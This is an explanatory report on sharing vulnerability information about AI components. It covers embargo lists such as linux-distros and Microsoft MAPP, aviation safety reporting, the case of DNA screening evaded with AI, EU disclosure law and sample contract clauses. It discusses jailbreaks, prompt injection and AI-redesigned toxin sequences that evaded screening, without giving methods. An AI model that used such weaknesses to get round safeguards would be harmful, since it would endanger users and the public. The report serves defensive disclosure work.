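Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, which different organisations assemble from largely the same open-source parts, so a flaw in one part can affect them all. The private mailing list linux-distros lets the distributions' security teams prepare fixes before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's terms.

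To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation and someone trusted to vouch for it. It must also have a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication. Distributions that take much longer are excluded because their users would gain little from a few days' head start. Applicants make their case on a public mailing list, where anyone can object.

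Members receive the report and, often, a proposed fix. They may use this information only to repair their own distribution and, in rare cases, to protect the servers on which their users' security depends. They may share it only with colleagues who need to take part in that work and have already accepted the same terms. Members may not release the fix early, even without an explanation, because the changed code could reveal the flaw.

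The embargo lasts at most 14 days, preferably fewer than seven. When it ends, whoever reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it. The reporter may hold back an exploit, though the policy encourages publishing it within another 30 days. Smaller companies outside the group are therefore at a disadvantage for at most two weeks, compared with about seven months for Meltdown and Spectre.

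A member that leaks information must immediately tell the reporter and the list, investigate what happened, and explain how it will prevent another leak, but the policy specifies no penalty.

Two weeks is usually enough because much of the work happens before the list is told of a flaw. Under the policy, reporters should consider going first to the developers of the affected software, so that a fix is ready when the distributions hear of the flaw. For flaws in the kernel, the core of Linux, reporters must do this and wait for the fix. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), a list administrator, conceded that 14 days might not be enough for many processor flaws and was glad that almost none of them had come to the list. A weakness that a developer can remove only by retraining a model would be just as hard to fix in that time.

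Members can now also leak information through AI services. Stanley suggested in April 2026 that maintainers should not use these services to write patches or advisories under embargo, because the operators may train on what users type and reveal it to others. Greg Dahlman replied that training a large model takes far longer than a 14-day embargo. He was more worried about AI coding tools that can read files without the user's approval. The slow pace of training would give less protection to a group with longer embargoes, and the group would need to tell members which tools they may use on its reports.

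### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month. It gives security firms details in advance through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fixes.

Microsoft admits firms to its sharing group if they sell security products or services to Microsoft customers, write their own protections and can show that they keep data safe. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not make or sell attack tools. They must also tell Microsoft if they have to report vulnerabilities to anyone else, such as a government.

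Members receive technical details, lists of malicious web addresses and sometimes *proof-of-concept code*, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. How much advance notice they get depends on how much Microsoft trusts them. New members get six or 24 hours, while experienced members that share data on attacks can get five days. Microsoft also invites a few firms to test its guidance before other members see it.

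Ten days after each release, members must tell Microsoft how useful the information was. After 30 days, they must report which vulnerabilities their products now protect against and provide data on how well those protections worked. Microsoft can suspend or expel members for making too little use of the information, as well as for leaking it.

*MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies from MAPP for a leak that breached its confidentiality agreement. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal (2025).

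### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that a researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in it at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft notified MAPP members about the SharePoint vulnerabilities on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and released its patch on 8 July.

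Attacks had already begun by then. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier and attributes the attacks to two groups working for the Chinese state and a third based in China. ProPublica reports that attackers also got around the incomplete patch and that Microsoft then issued a stronger one. The attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

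On 25 July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP. In August, Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that several experts thought a rogue member was the most likely explanation. Microsoft disclosed no findings and would not discuss the status of its investigation, though its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". China denied involvement in the attacks.

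The dates are consistent with a leak but don't prove one. The attackers may have learned of the flaw from somebody connected with the May contest, or found it themselves. The patch did not yet exist when the first attacks began, but the attackers could have studied it to prepare the later ones. The time a suspected member had to pass on the details also depends on when it was notified. Chinese members were entitled to at least 24 hours' warning. A member that got only this minimum would have heard on 7 July, the day of the first known attempts, and would have had only hours. A member notified on 24 June would have had almost two weeks.

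Microsoft changed the programme's rules in July without announcing that it had found a culprit. Firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer receive proof-of-concept code. The spokesman said they would get only a general written description, at the same time as the patch. The current rules allow them general information six hours before the patch.

The change mainly affects Chinese firms. A 2021 Chinese law gives companies and researchers 48 hours to tell a ministry about any vulnerability they find. A firm with 24 hours' notice could have waited until the patch was public and still met that deadline, but the concern is that the government could ask for the information sooner. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government". Experts quoted in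 The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) said that Chinese security firms are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking.

Microsoft restricted the detail it shared, so it did not have to prove who had leaked or expel every firm subject to such a law. Its public list of members still includes Alibaba and Baidu. These firms' customers may now get protection later, which is a real drawback if no member leaked. But a confidentiality agreement cannot release a company from the law of its own country, so a supplier has to consider that law before deciding what to send.

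### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at other airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to a regulator that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

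Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the strip and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. After that, NASA has no record of who wrote the report, so it cannot leak the name.

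If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. NASA also puts many other reports into a public database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter. Only the reporting stage is closed, since anyone can read the database and newsletter without being vetted or signing a confidentiality agreement.

The law protects reporters in two ways. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence for a penalty, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have a clean record for the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still record the violation.

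Airlines share more sensitive data in a smaller group hosted by MITRE, which also runs the CVE catalogue. An airline can compare its flights with the whole industry without seeing a named competitor's data.

Much of NASA's system works only because accidents don't involve an attacker. A pilot who reads that a runway sign is confusing will take more care there, and hardly anyone could use the report to cause a crash, so NASA can publish it before the airport replaces the sign. By contrast, removing the reporter's name from a published jailbreak protects the reporter but leaves the jailbreak just as usable.

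Past reports are also a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks. If pilots stop misreading a sign, the danger has probably gone, but when reports of one jailbreak stop, attackers may have switched to another. Immunity is also easier to grant in aviation because a pilot rarely gains anything by making a mistake. An attacker might break into a system and then file a report to try to avoid punishment, so an immunity rule for AI would have to limit what reporters may do before they report.

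A neutral host and separation from enforcement also help when there is an adversary, because people are reluctant to report their own failures to an authority that can punish them, whether the failure is a missed altitude or an insecure server.

Firms could report some weaknesses in AI components through an open system like NASA's. For example, if a model misreads badly scanned CVs, other firms would benefit from knowing, and an applicant would gain little by sending a bad scan. But before publishing each report, the host would have to check whether it could be misused.

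### The DNA-screening case

Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for genes that could cause harm. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein scientist David Baker tested whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that the screening software no longer recognised it. They sent redesigned sequences for one toxin to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). The researchers presented their results at a workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper.

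They followed his advice and worked privately with the DNA companies and the makers of the screening software. The group tested the software on more redesigned proteins, then wrote and installed patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's summary of the work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues did not publish the results until October 2025, when *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in the journal Science.

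| | Set of sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patches | AI-redesigned versions of one toxin, 2023 | Virtually none caught |
| After the patches | The most dangerous sequences in a later, larger test | 97% caught |

The two results come from different sets of sequences, so the difference between them does not measure exactly how much the patches helped. GlobalSpec adds that the sequences were computer predictions and that nobody knows how the proteins would really behave. Several of the paper's authors also work for companies that make or use the screening software, so they were partly evaluating their own work. The patches were only a mitigation, because 3% of the most dangerous sequences still got through.

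Scientists are normally expected to publish their data so that others can check their results. Here, the data most useful for checking the result would also have been the most useful to an attacker. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, which controls access in tiers according to how dangerous the material is. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and provides for a successor if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

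This kind of access lets independent scientists check the work without giving the data to everyone. However, it relies on the reviewers' judgement, and IBBIS cannot recall downloaded copies.

The researchers kept the weakness secret for two years, longer than the 14 days allowed on linux-distros. They had used open-source design software, so someone else could have found the same weakness in the meantime. But a small number of companies could protect much of the industry by installing the patches, and publication would not have warned anyone else who could act. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion report, calls making DNA a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. An AI model can be a similar choke point if it is hosted, but not if anyone can download its weights.

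### Which features carry over to AI components

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and research ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Several features of the existing groups would suit AI components, though some need changes.

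| Feature | Where it comes from | Use for AI components |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members that can protect users quickly | linux-distros, MAPP | Carries over directly |
| Labels that limit onward sharing | ISACs | Carries over if the label also covers customers and cloud hosts |
| Embargo of at most 14 days | linux-distros | Suits code libraries, but is too short for most retraining |
| Less detail for members with conflicting legal duties | MAPP | Carries over directly |
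| Reports on how members used a warning | MAPP | Carries over directly |
| Neutral host, separate from enforcement | Aviation; partly E-ISAC | Carries over, but the host must also keep the content secure |
| Immunity for honest reporters | Aviation | Needs a regulator with the power to grant it |
| Publishing reports once names are removed | Aviation | Safe only if attackers cannot use the content |
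| Tiered access to research data | DNA screening | Suits collections of jailbreaks and other test inputs |

Anonymity is harder to preserve for AI suppliers than for pilots, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies make the most widely used models. A screening firm that receives a warning also needs to know whether it concerns its own model and version. A host can therefore hide the customer or researcher who reported a weakness, but it usually cannot hide the supplier without making the warning useless. Suppliers will need another reason to take part, such as access to the warnings that others submit.

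Closed groups can also leave out companies that need a warning. ISACs group companies by industry, but a bank, a hospital and a screening firm may all use the same model. A warning sent only through FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group, would reach the bank but not the others. The Frontier Model Forum includes model developers but leaves out the companies that build on their models.

A group built around one component, such as a model or library, would let all of its users apply, and the supplier would send each member the information it needs. MAPP is the closest to this design and shows that one supplier can run such a group for many recipients. But Microsoft alone decides who joins. It also investigated the suspected leak itself and disclosed no findings, so members could not tell whether the warnings they had received had helped the attackers. An AI supplier could keep control of the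 technical details while an outside body handles admissions and investigates leaks.

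## Writing the terms before a weakness is found

The screening firm and its suppliers may not belong to a common sharing group, so what they owe one another depends on their contracts and the law. They should settle the terms early, because Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident. He recommends that contracts specify what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide information its customer needs.

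### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces that article of the EU's AI Act with the changes of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a part of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph now names AI models among the parts, but it does not list what the information must include.

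Paragraph 2 contains such a list, but it covers cases where one company sells an AI system for ordinary uses and another turns it into a high-risk system, for example by adapting an office assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The screening firm built its own system around a model, so it probably cannot rely on paragraph 2, but it can copy the words "known limitations and failure modes" into its agreement under paragraph 4.

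Paragraph 4 also exempts open-source suppliers such as the vLLM maintainers, but not developers that give away a general-purpose model.

Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 does not require anyone to share anything, so the drafters may have meant paragraph 4. Schnurr cites a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) under which suppliers' duties to share should not compromise their trade secrets. Recitals guide interpretation but are not rules, so a supplier should write the protection it wants into the agreement.

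What the firm needs to know depends largely on Article 15, which requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of a second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and its maker formally declares that it does. This rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the firm will still have to ask the developer about bad scans and mixed alphabets.

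The high-risk rules will apply to recruitment tools and the Act's other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. The firm has little reason to wait for the others, since a three-year contract signed now will still be running on both dates.

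The Act also allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it does not appear to have done so by December 2026. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In the meantime, firms can borrow from other templates. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), by a group of technology lawyers, includes clauses on robustness, cybersecurity and a duty to inform. Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* are meant for public bodies that buy AI, so they fit component suppliers less well. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that a revision left the clauses' article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity almost unchanged.

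### Who starts the exchange

Schnurr would combine information that suppliers volunteer (*push*) with information that customers request (*pull*). Push can alert the firm to a weakness it has never heard of. But the supplier has to keep a current contact for every customer, and customers who receive too many irrelevant notices may stop reading them. Pull suits questions about the firm's own use and investigations in which the firm can describe what went wrong.

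Answering requests is a lot of work for a supplier with thousands of customers. Schnurr would let the supplier refuse any request that isn't necessary for a specific duty under the Act, but would let customers ask more about components that strongly affect their system's risks. These rules should spare the makers of minor tools long questionnaires, but they work badly in an emergency, when the firm may know only that its rankings changed overnight and not yet which legal duty is at stake. The contract could therefore let customers give a dated description of the problem as a sufficient reason for asking. Suppliers can also save effort by sending the answer to one customer's question to every other customer it concerns.

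### A supplier two steps away

Suppose the firm gets its model through the cloud company and has never dealt with the developer. Schnurr compares two ways for the developer's information to reach the firm.

The first is a direct agreement between the firm and every supplier. Warnings arrive quickly and engineers can talk to each other. The wording of paragraph 4 also favours this reading. But the firm may not know who all its suppliers are. An AI agent that calls outside web services may choose some of them while running.

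The second is a chain, in which the developer tells the cloud company, which then tells the firm. Schnurr prefers the chain because it needs fewer agreements and follows existing contracts.

Each company in the chain can delay or lose a warning. If the developer and the cloud company each have 72 hours to pass it on, the firm may hear six days after the developer did, while Rapid7's average time from disclosure to attack was three days. If each company forwards nine out of ten relevant warnings, 81% get through two companies and 73% get through three. The cloud company may also not know that anyone uses the model to rank applicants, and so drop a warning that the model gives too much weight to lists of skills.

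Schnurr would also limit the duties in paragraph 4 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. He argues that rules for high-risk AI would otherwise apply to ordinary digital services whose owners don't know who is using them. He would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they have such a contract and knew about and accepted the use.

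In this example, the developer would then have no duty to the firm under the Act. The cloud company would have to obtain the information, but paragraph 4 barely covers contracts further up the chain, so the developer could refuse. Schnurr acknowledges this gap and asks for regulatory guidance on it. His limit would also undo much of the rule on free general-purpose models. A firm that downloads one usually has only a standard licence, which is hardly a contract concerning its recruitment tool, so the duty would not apply to most developers of downloadable models.

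The limit is reasonable for tailored documentation, which takes the supplier time to prepare for each customer. But it is hard to defend for urgent warnings, because a developer can send the same message to everyone who has registered an address. The vLLM project already gives advance notice to organisations that have no commercial contract with it. Until the law is clearer, the firm can ask the cloud company to get the developer to promise to warn the cloud company's customers directly.

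### Public, private and third-party channels

The parties also need to choose a channel for each kind of information. Publication costs the least and reaches users whom the supplier can't identify, but it also reaches attackers. In a private exchange, the supplier can share details and the customer can ask follow-up questions, though each customer may need its own confidentiality agreement. Sending the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party, as Schnurr suggests, keeps it from customers that might leak it or use it to compete.

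A third party can fit within the existing rules if the contract requires it to report back to the provider, but telling only a regulator would need new guidance. For example, the developer could give a working exploit to an independent laboratory, which would test the firm's configuration and tell the firm only whether it is affected and which setting to change. The firm could then protect itself without seeing the exploit. However, this would take longer and add another organisation that could leak.

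Regulators may not receive much information unless they ask for it. Under the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code for model developers, authorities get the documentation intended for them only when the AI Office requests it, and the request can cover only what they strictly need. This may be enough for checking compliance later, but it will rarely help a firm that is under attack.

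### The main clauses

Each party should name a security contact and a deputy, provide an encrypted way to reach them directly, and occasionally check that somebody answers. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of the products it covers to give users a single point of contact that isn't limited to automated tools.

The contract must also identify the components it covers. A firm can't act on a warning about one version of a model if it doesn't know which version its cloud host is running. The contract should therefore list exact versions, including those of small add-on files and batches of purchased data. For a hosted model, the supplier should promise to announce changes in advance.

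If the terms require a supplier to report only "confirmed" or "material" weaknesses, it can put off confirming one or decide that it is immaterial. It is harder to delay or avoid reporting when the terms name specific events, such as a credible report of an attack, a failure that somebody can reproduce, or an incident at another customer with the same component. Schnurr recommends sharing incidents at other customers, which the firm could not discover alone. The firm should also have to report weaknesses to the supplier, because it may be the first to notice a new trick in applicants' CVs.

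The time limit should start when a party receives the report and apply to a short first notice that gives the affected versions and any protective steps. A supplier can promise to send this notice quickly even if it doesn't know how long a repair will take.

Like the Traffic Light label AMBER, a standard confidentiality agreement can stop a warning from being passed on, because it often forbids the recipient to tell outsiders such as a cloud host or an employer. The contract should specify whom the recipient may tell and how much, and make any Traffic Light label binding. It should also let the recipient use the information only to test, protect and repair its own products, so that a customer cannot use a developer's failure reports to advertise a rival model. If the input that reproduces a failure is a real person's CV, the sender should replace it with an invented one that causes the same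 failure.

Each party should have the right to publish after an agreed date, or to publish protective advice sooner if attacks have begun. Suppliers may ask for a veto over publication, which would remove the pressure that deadlines are meant to create. Some bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, require researchers to keep weaknesses secret indefinitely, and a customer that reports a weakness should refuse such terms. The firm should also be free at any time to tell employers and applicants that certain results were unreliable, without explaining how to reproduce the failure.

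Some of these duties must outlast the contract. The firm may keep using its fine-tuned copy of the model after it stops paying for support, and an applicant may challenge a ranking from a year earlier. The duty to warn should therefore last as long as the firm may use a covered version, and the duty of confidentiality should last until the weakness is public. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to handle vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that they must report exploited vulnerabilities even after that period ends.

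### Duties to report to maintainers and governments

A contract cannot remove a legal duty to report. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Software that the firm installs on employers' computers would normally be covered. A tool that employers use only through a browser might not be, and the Commission issued guidance in July 2026 that deals partly with such cases.

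Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is open source. The maker must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and share any fix it has written. A maker that repaired a fault in vLLM, for instance, would have to send the repair to the library's maintainers. Article 13(6) does not require the maintainers to warn the library's other users, so whether those users are warned depends on the project's own policy. The duty applies only from 11 December 2027, the date that the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives for the Act's main obligations.

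Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, on reports to the authorities, has applied since 11 September 2026. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, single it out among the Act's new rules on coordination. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a patch or mitigation becomes available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that one online form reaches both ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the response teams of the countries where the product is available.

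The maker must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for doing so. The firm's contracts should therefore require suppliers to warn it no later than they warn the authorities.

China's 2021 rule, which led Microsoft to restrict its early warnings, requires much broader reporting.

| | EU, Article 13(6) | EU, Article 14 | China, 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities covered | Any that a maker finds in a component | Those that attackers are exploiting | Any that a company finds in its products |
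| Recipient | The component's maker or maintainer | National response teams and ENISA | A government ministry |
| Time limit | None in hours or days | 24 hours, then 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Applies from | December 2027 | September 2026 | September 2021 |

The Chinese rule also forbids giving information about unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A model developer in China might therefore hesitate to warn a European company that builds on its model. If the company reports a vulnerability to the developer, the Chinese government may learn of it within two days. The parties should tell each other about such duties before they sign.

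### The danger of a government store

Critics of mandatory reporting object that governments would hold a store of unpatched vulnerabilities. An attacker who broke into it would get them all, and a government might use them for spying. Sharing the reports adds to the risk, since a notification about a product sold throughout the EU may go to 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

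Defenders of the EU rule can reply that the store would be small and would contain little detail. The rule covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, which are a small minority and already known to at least one attacker. The 72-hour notification gives only the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit, and the maker can indicate how sensitive the information is. A fuller description can wait until there is a patch or mitigation. In exceptional circumstances, the first national team to receive a notification can delay passing it to the others, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

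This answer works fairly well for the EU rule but not for China's, which also covers vulnerabilities that no attacker has found. Even in Europe, other attackers could use a general description, and users have to trust their governments not to exploit the vulnerability before the patch arrives. A maker can reduce the risk by leaving exploits and inputs that reproduce the vulnerability out of its early notifications, since the Act does not require them.

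### Competition law and liability

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating their prices or business plans by exchanging information. A supplier's warning to its customer seldom raises this problem, but a group of competing model developers has to be more careful, because performance figures and release dates may reveal commercial plans. Schnurr says a shared database of AI incidents would need safeguards for competition law, among other matters.

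The group can limit its exchanges to what members need to repair or avoid a weakness. Each member should decide for itself whether to stop buying from a supplier, since a joint decision could look like a boycott. If one developer holds back a finished fix under an embargo until a slower rival is ready, the group should record the security reason and the end date. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

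Suppliers may also fear that a warning will be used against them in a lawsuit. The parties can agree in the contract that sending a warning is not an admission of fault, and that an honest early warning is not a breach if it turns out to be wrong. The supplier should remain responsible for the weakness and for sending the warning late. Otherwise it could avoid liability for a carelessly made product just by sending a warning. Such a clause binds only the parties, so a rejected applicant could still sue. A warning also creates a risk for the recipient, because a firm that keeps using its rankings after being told they are unreliable will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

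### The US sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a US law meant to reduce these fears. People often call it "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. It protects companies from some liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of cyber threats with one another or with the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

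The Act was written to last ten years, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that it lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days after 30 January 2026. The current extension runs to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the Act renewed until 2035. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that a House bill introduced on 8 December would briefly extend the Act again.

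Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share information or expanding their sharing, an effect that would be hard to see in existing groups' figures.

It is also unclear how much of the information in an AI channel the Act protects. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so a flaw in vLLM should qualify. A jailbreak is less certain to qualify, and a model's trouble with badly scanned CVs probably does not. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission.

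A US company should therefore not rely on the Act alone for its channel. It can put confidentiality and the rule on admissions into its contracts, but a contract cannot give it an antitrust exemption. A group of competitors should therefore take legal advice on what they may share if the Act lapses.

### Sample clauses for the screening tool

The following terms are for the screening firm ("the Firm") and the cloud company that supplies its model ("the Supplier"). The numbers are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording for the relevant country.

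1. **Contacts.** Each party names a security contact and a deputy, and tests the other's contacts every six months.
2. **Components.** The attached list gives the exact version and origin of every model, library, dataset and add-on file that the Supplier provides. The Supplier announces changes 30 days ahead, or immediately if an urgent security fix leaves no time.
3. **Triggers.** Each party notifies the other when it receives a credible report that (a) an attacker is exploiting a weakness in a listed component, (b) someone can reproduce a failure that could alter rankings or expose applicants' data, or (c) a listed component has caused an incident at another customer.
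4. **Time.** The first notice is due within 24 hours for (a) and 72 hours for (b) and (c), and never later than a report to an authority on the same matter. It gives the known affected versions and any protective step. A party may not wait for a patch or a full explanation.
5. **Questions.** The Supplier answers the Firm's questions about weaknesses within five working days, or one if the Firm suspects an incident. If it considers an answer too sensitive, it gives the information to an agreed independent expert, who tells the Firm whether it is affected and what to do.
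6. **The developer.** The Supplier obtains equivalent promises from the model's developer and forwards the developer's warnings within 24 hours. If the developer refuses, the Supplier tells the Firm before the Firm signs.
7. **Use and onward sharing.** The recipient uses the information only to test, protect and repair its own products and to check past results. It may inform staff and contractors who need to act. The Firm may tell employers and applicants which results are unreliable and what to do, but not how to reproduce the weakness.
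8. **Authorities.** Each party lists the governments to which it must report weaknesses. It may always make a report that the law requires, and informs the other party at the same time unless the law forbids this.
9. **Publication.** Either party may publish on the date they agree for that weakness, or after 90 days if they agree on none. If attacks have begun, either may publish protective advice at once.
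10. **Liability.** A notice is not an admission of fault. It does not excuse the weakness or a late notice.
11. **After the contract.** Clauses 3, 4 and 6 continue for as long as the Firm may use a listed component, and for at least two years. Clause 7 continues until the weakness is public, and clauses 8 to 10 continue for any weakness reported under these terms.

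## Choosing where to send a weakness in an AI model

The sample clauses specify whom the screening firm and the cloud company should notify. An outside researcher who finds a weakness in the model has no such contract, and the screening firm has none with other developers whose models may share the weakness. Anyone without such a contract needs a reporting route that reaches people who can act. They should read its terms before reporting, because some terms forbid the finder from telling anyone else, even after the weakness is repaired.

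### Whether the weakness needs a private channel

Many weaknesses in models don't need to be kept secret. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, generally tells developers about security vulnerabilities before it tells the public. It decides case by case whether to give developers any advance notice of behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a finding must be reproducible and widely considered undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to do concrete, near-term harm with it, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. Ordinary software vulnerabilities usually qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer about the weakness. It waits longer only if both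 sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix it.

For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation, deception and hate speech, Transluce considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the advance notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Publicity may do more good than secrecy if customers can use the information to choose a safer product and attackers would learn little from it.

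By these tests, the screening firm can say openly that its model misreads badly scanned CVs, but it should report a universal jailbreak in the same model privately. The model also gives too much weight to lists of skills. This weakness is harder to classify, because dishonest applicants could exploit it but the developer may have no specific fix. The firm could tell employers to check the skills that applicants claim, without publishing the wording that raises scores most.

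If a security vulnerability must have a feasible fix, a jailbreak that nobody can repair doesn't count as one, however dangerous it is, and advance notice becomes optional. Transluce covers most such cases with an exception that lets it withhold information likely to do more harm than good, especially about models with downloadable weights. But an outsider often can't tell whether a fix exists, so it is safer to keep a dangerous weakness private at first and let the developer explain how it can respond.

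Transluce may also hold back some of the inputs that trigger a weakness. If a finder sends every example, the developer can block those examples without fixing the underlying problem, and the finder has none left to test the repair with. Transluce may also skip advance notice to developers that have retaliated against researchers, or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

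### Suppliers without a channel

The obvious recipient is the model's developer, but many AI companies are not set up to receive such a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks.

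Model providers were the most likely to say which AI reports they accept. Companies that sell applications built on generative models, as the screening firm does, typically said nothing about AI. A third group, often data-science companies, rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. The sample came from lists kept by the market-research company Gartner, and smaller companies not on those lists may well do worse.

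Even a company with a policy may refuse the report. The table gives the share of vendors that accepted each type of problem.

| Type of problem | Share accepting reports |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it (model extraction) | 90% |
| Inputs altered to cause a wrong answer (adversarial examples) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 17% |

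These can't be shares of all 264 vendors, since only 48 mentioned AI risks, so they presumably cover the vendors that took a position on each problem. Vendors mostly accept reports of technical attacks, but most of the 320 recorded AI incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies concerned content safety. Vendors are therefore most likely to turn away reports of the kind of problem that most often causes public incidents.

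### What each route allows

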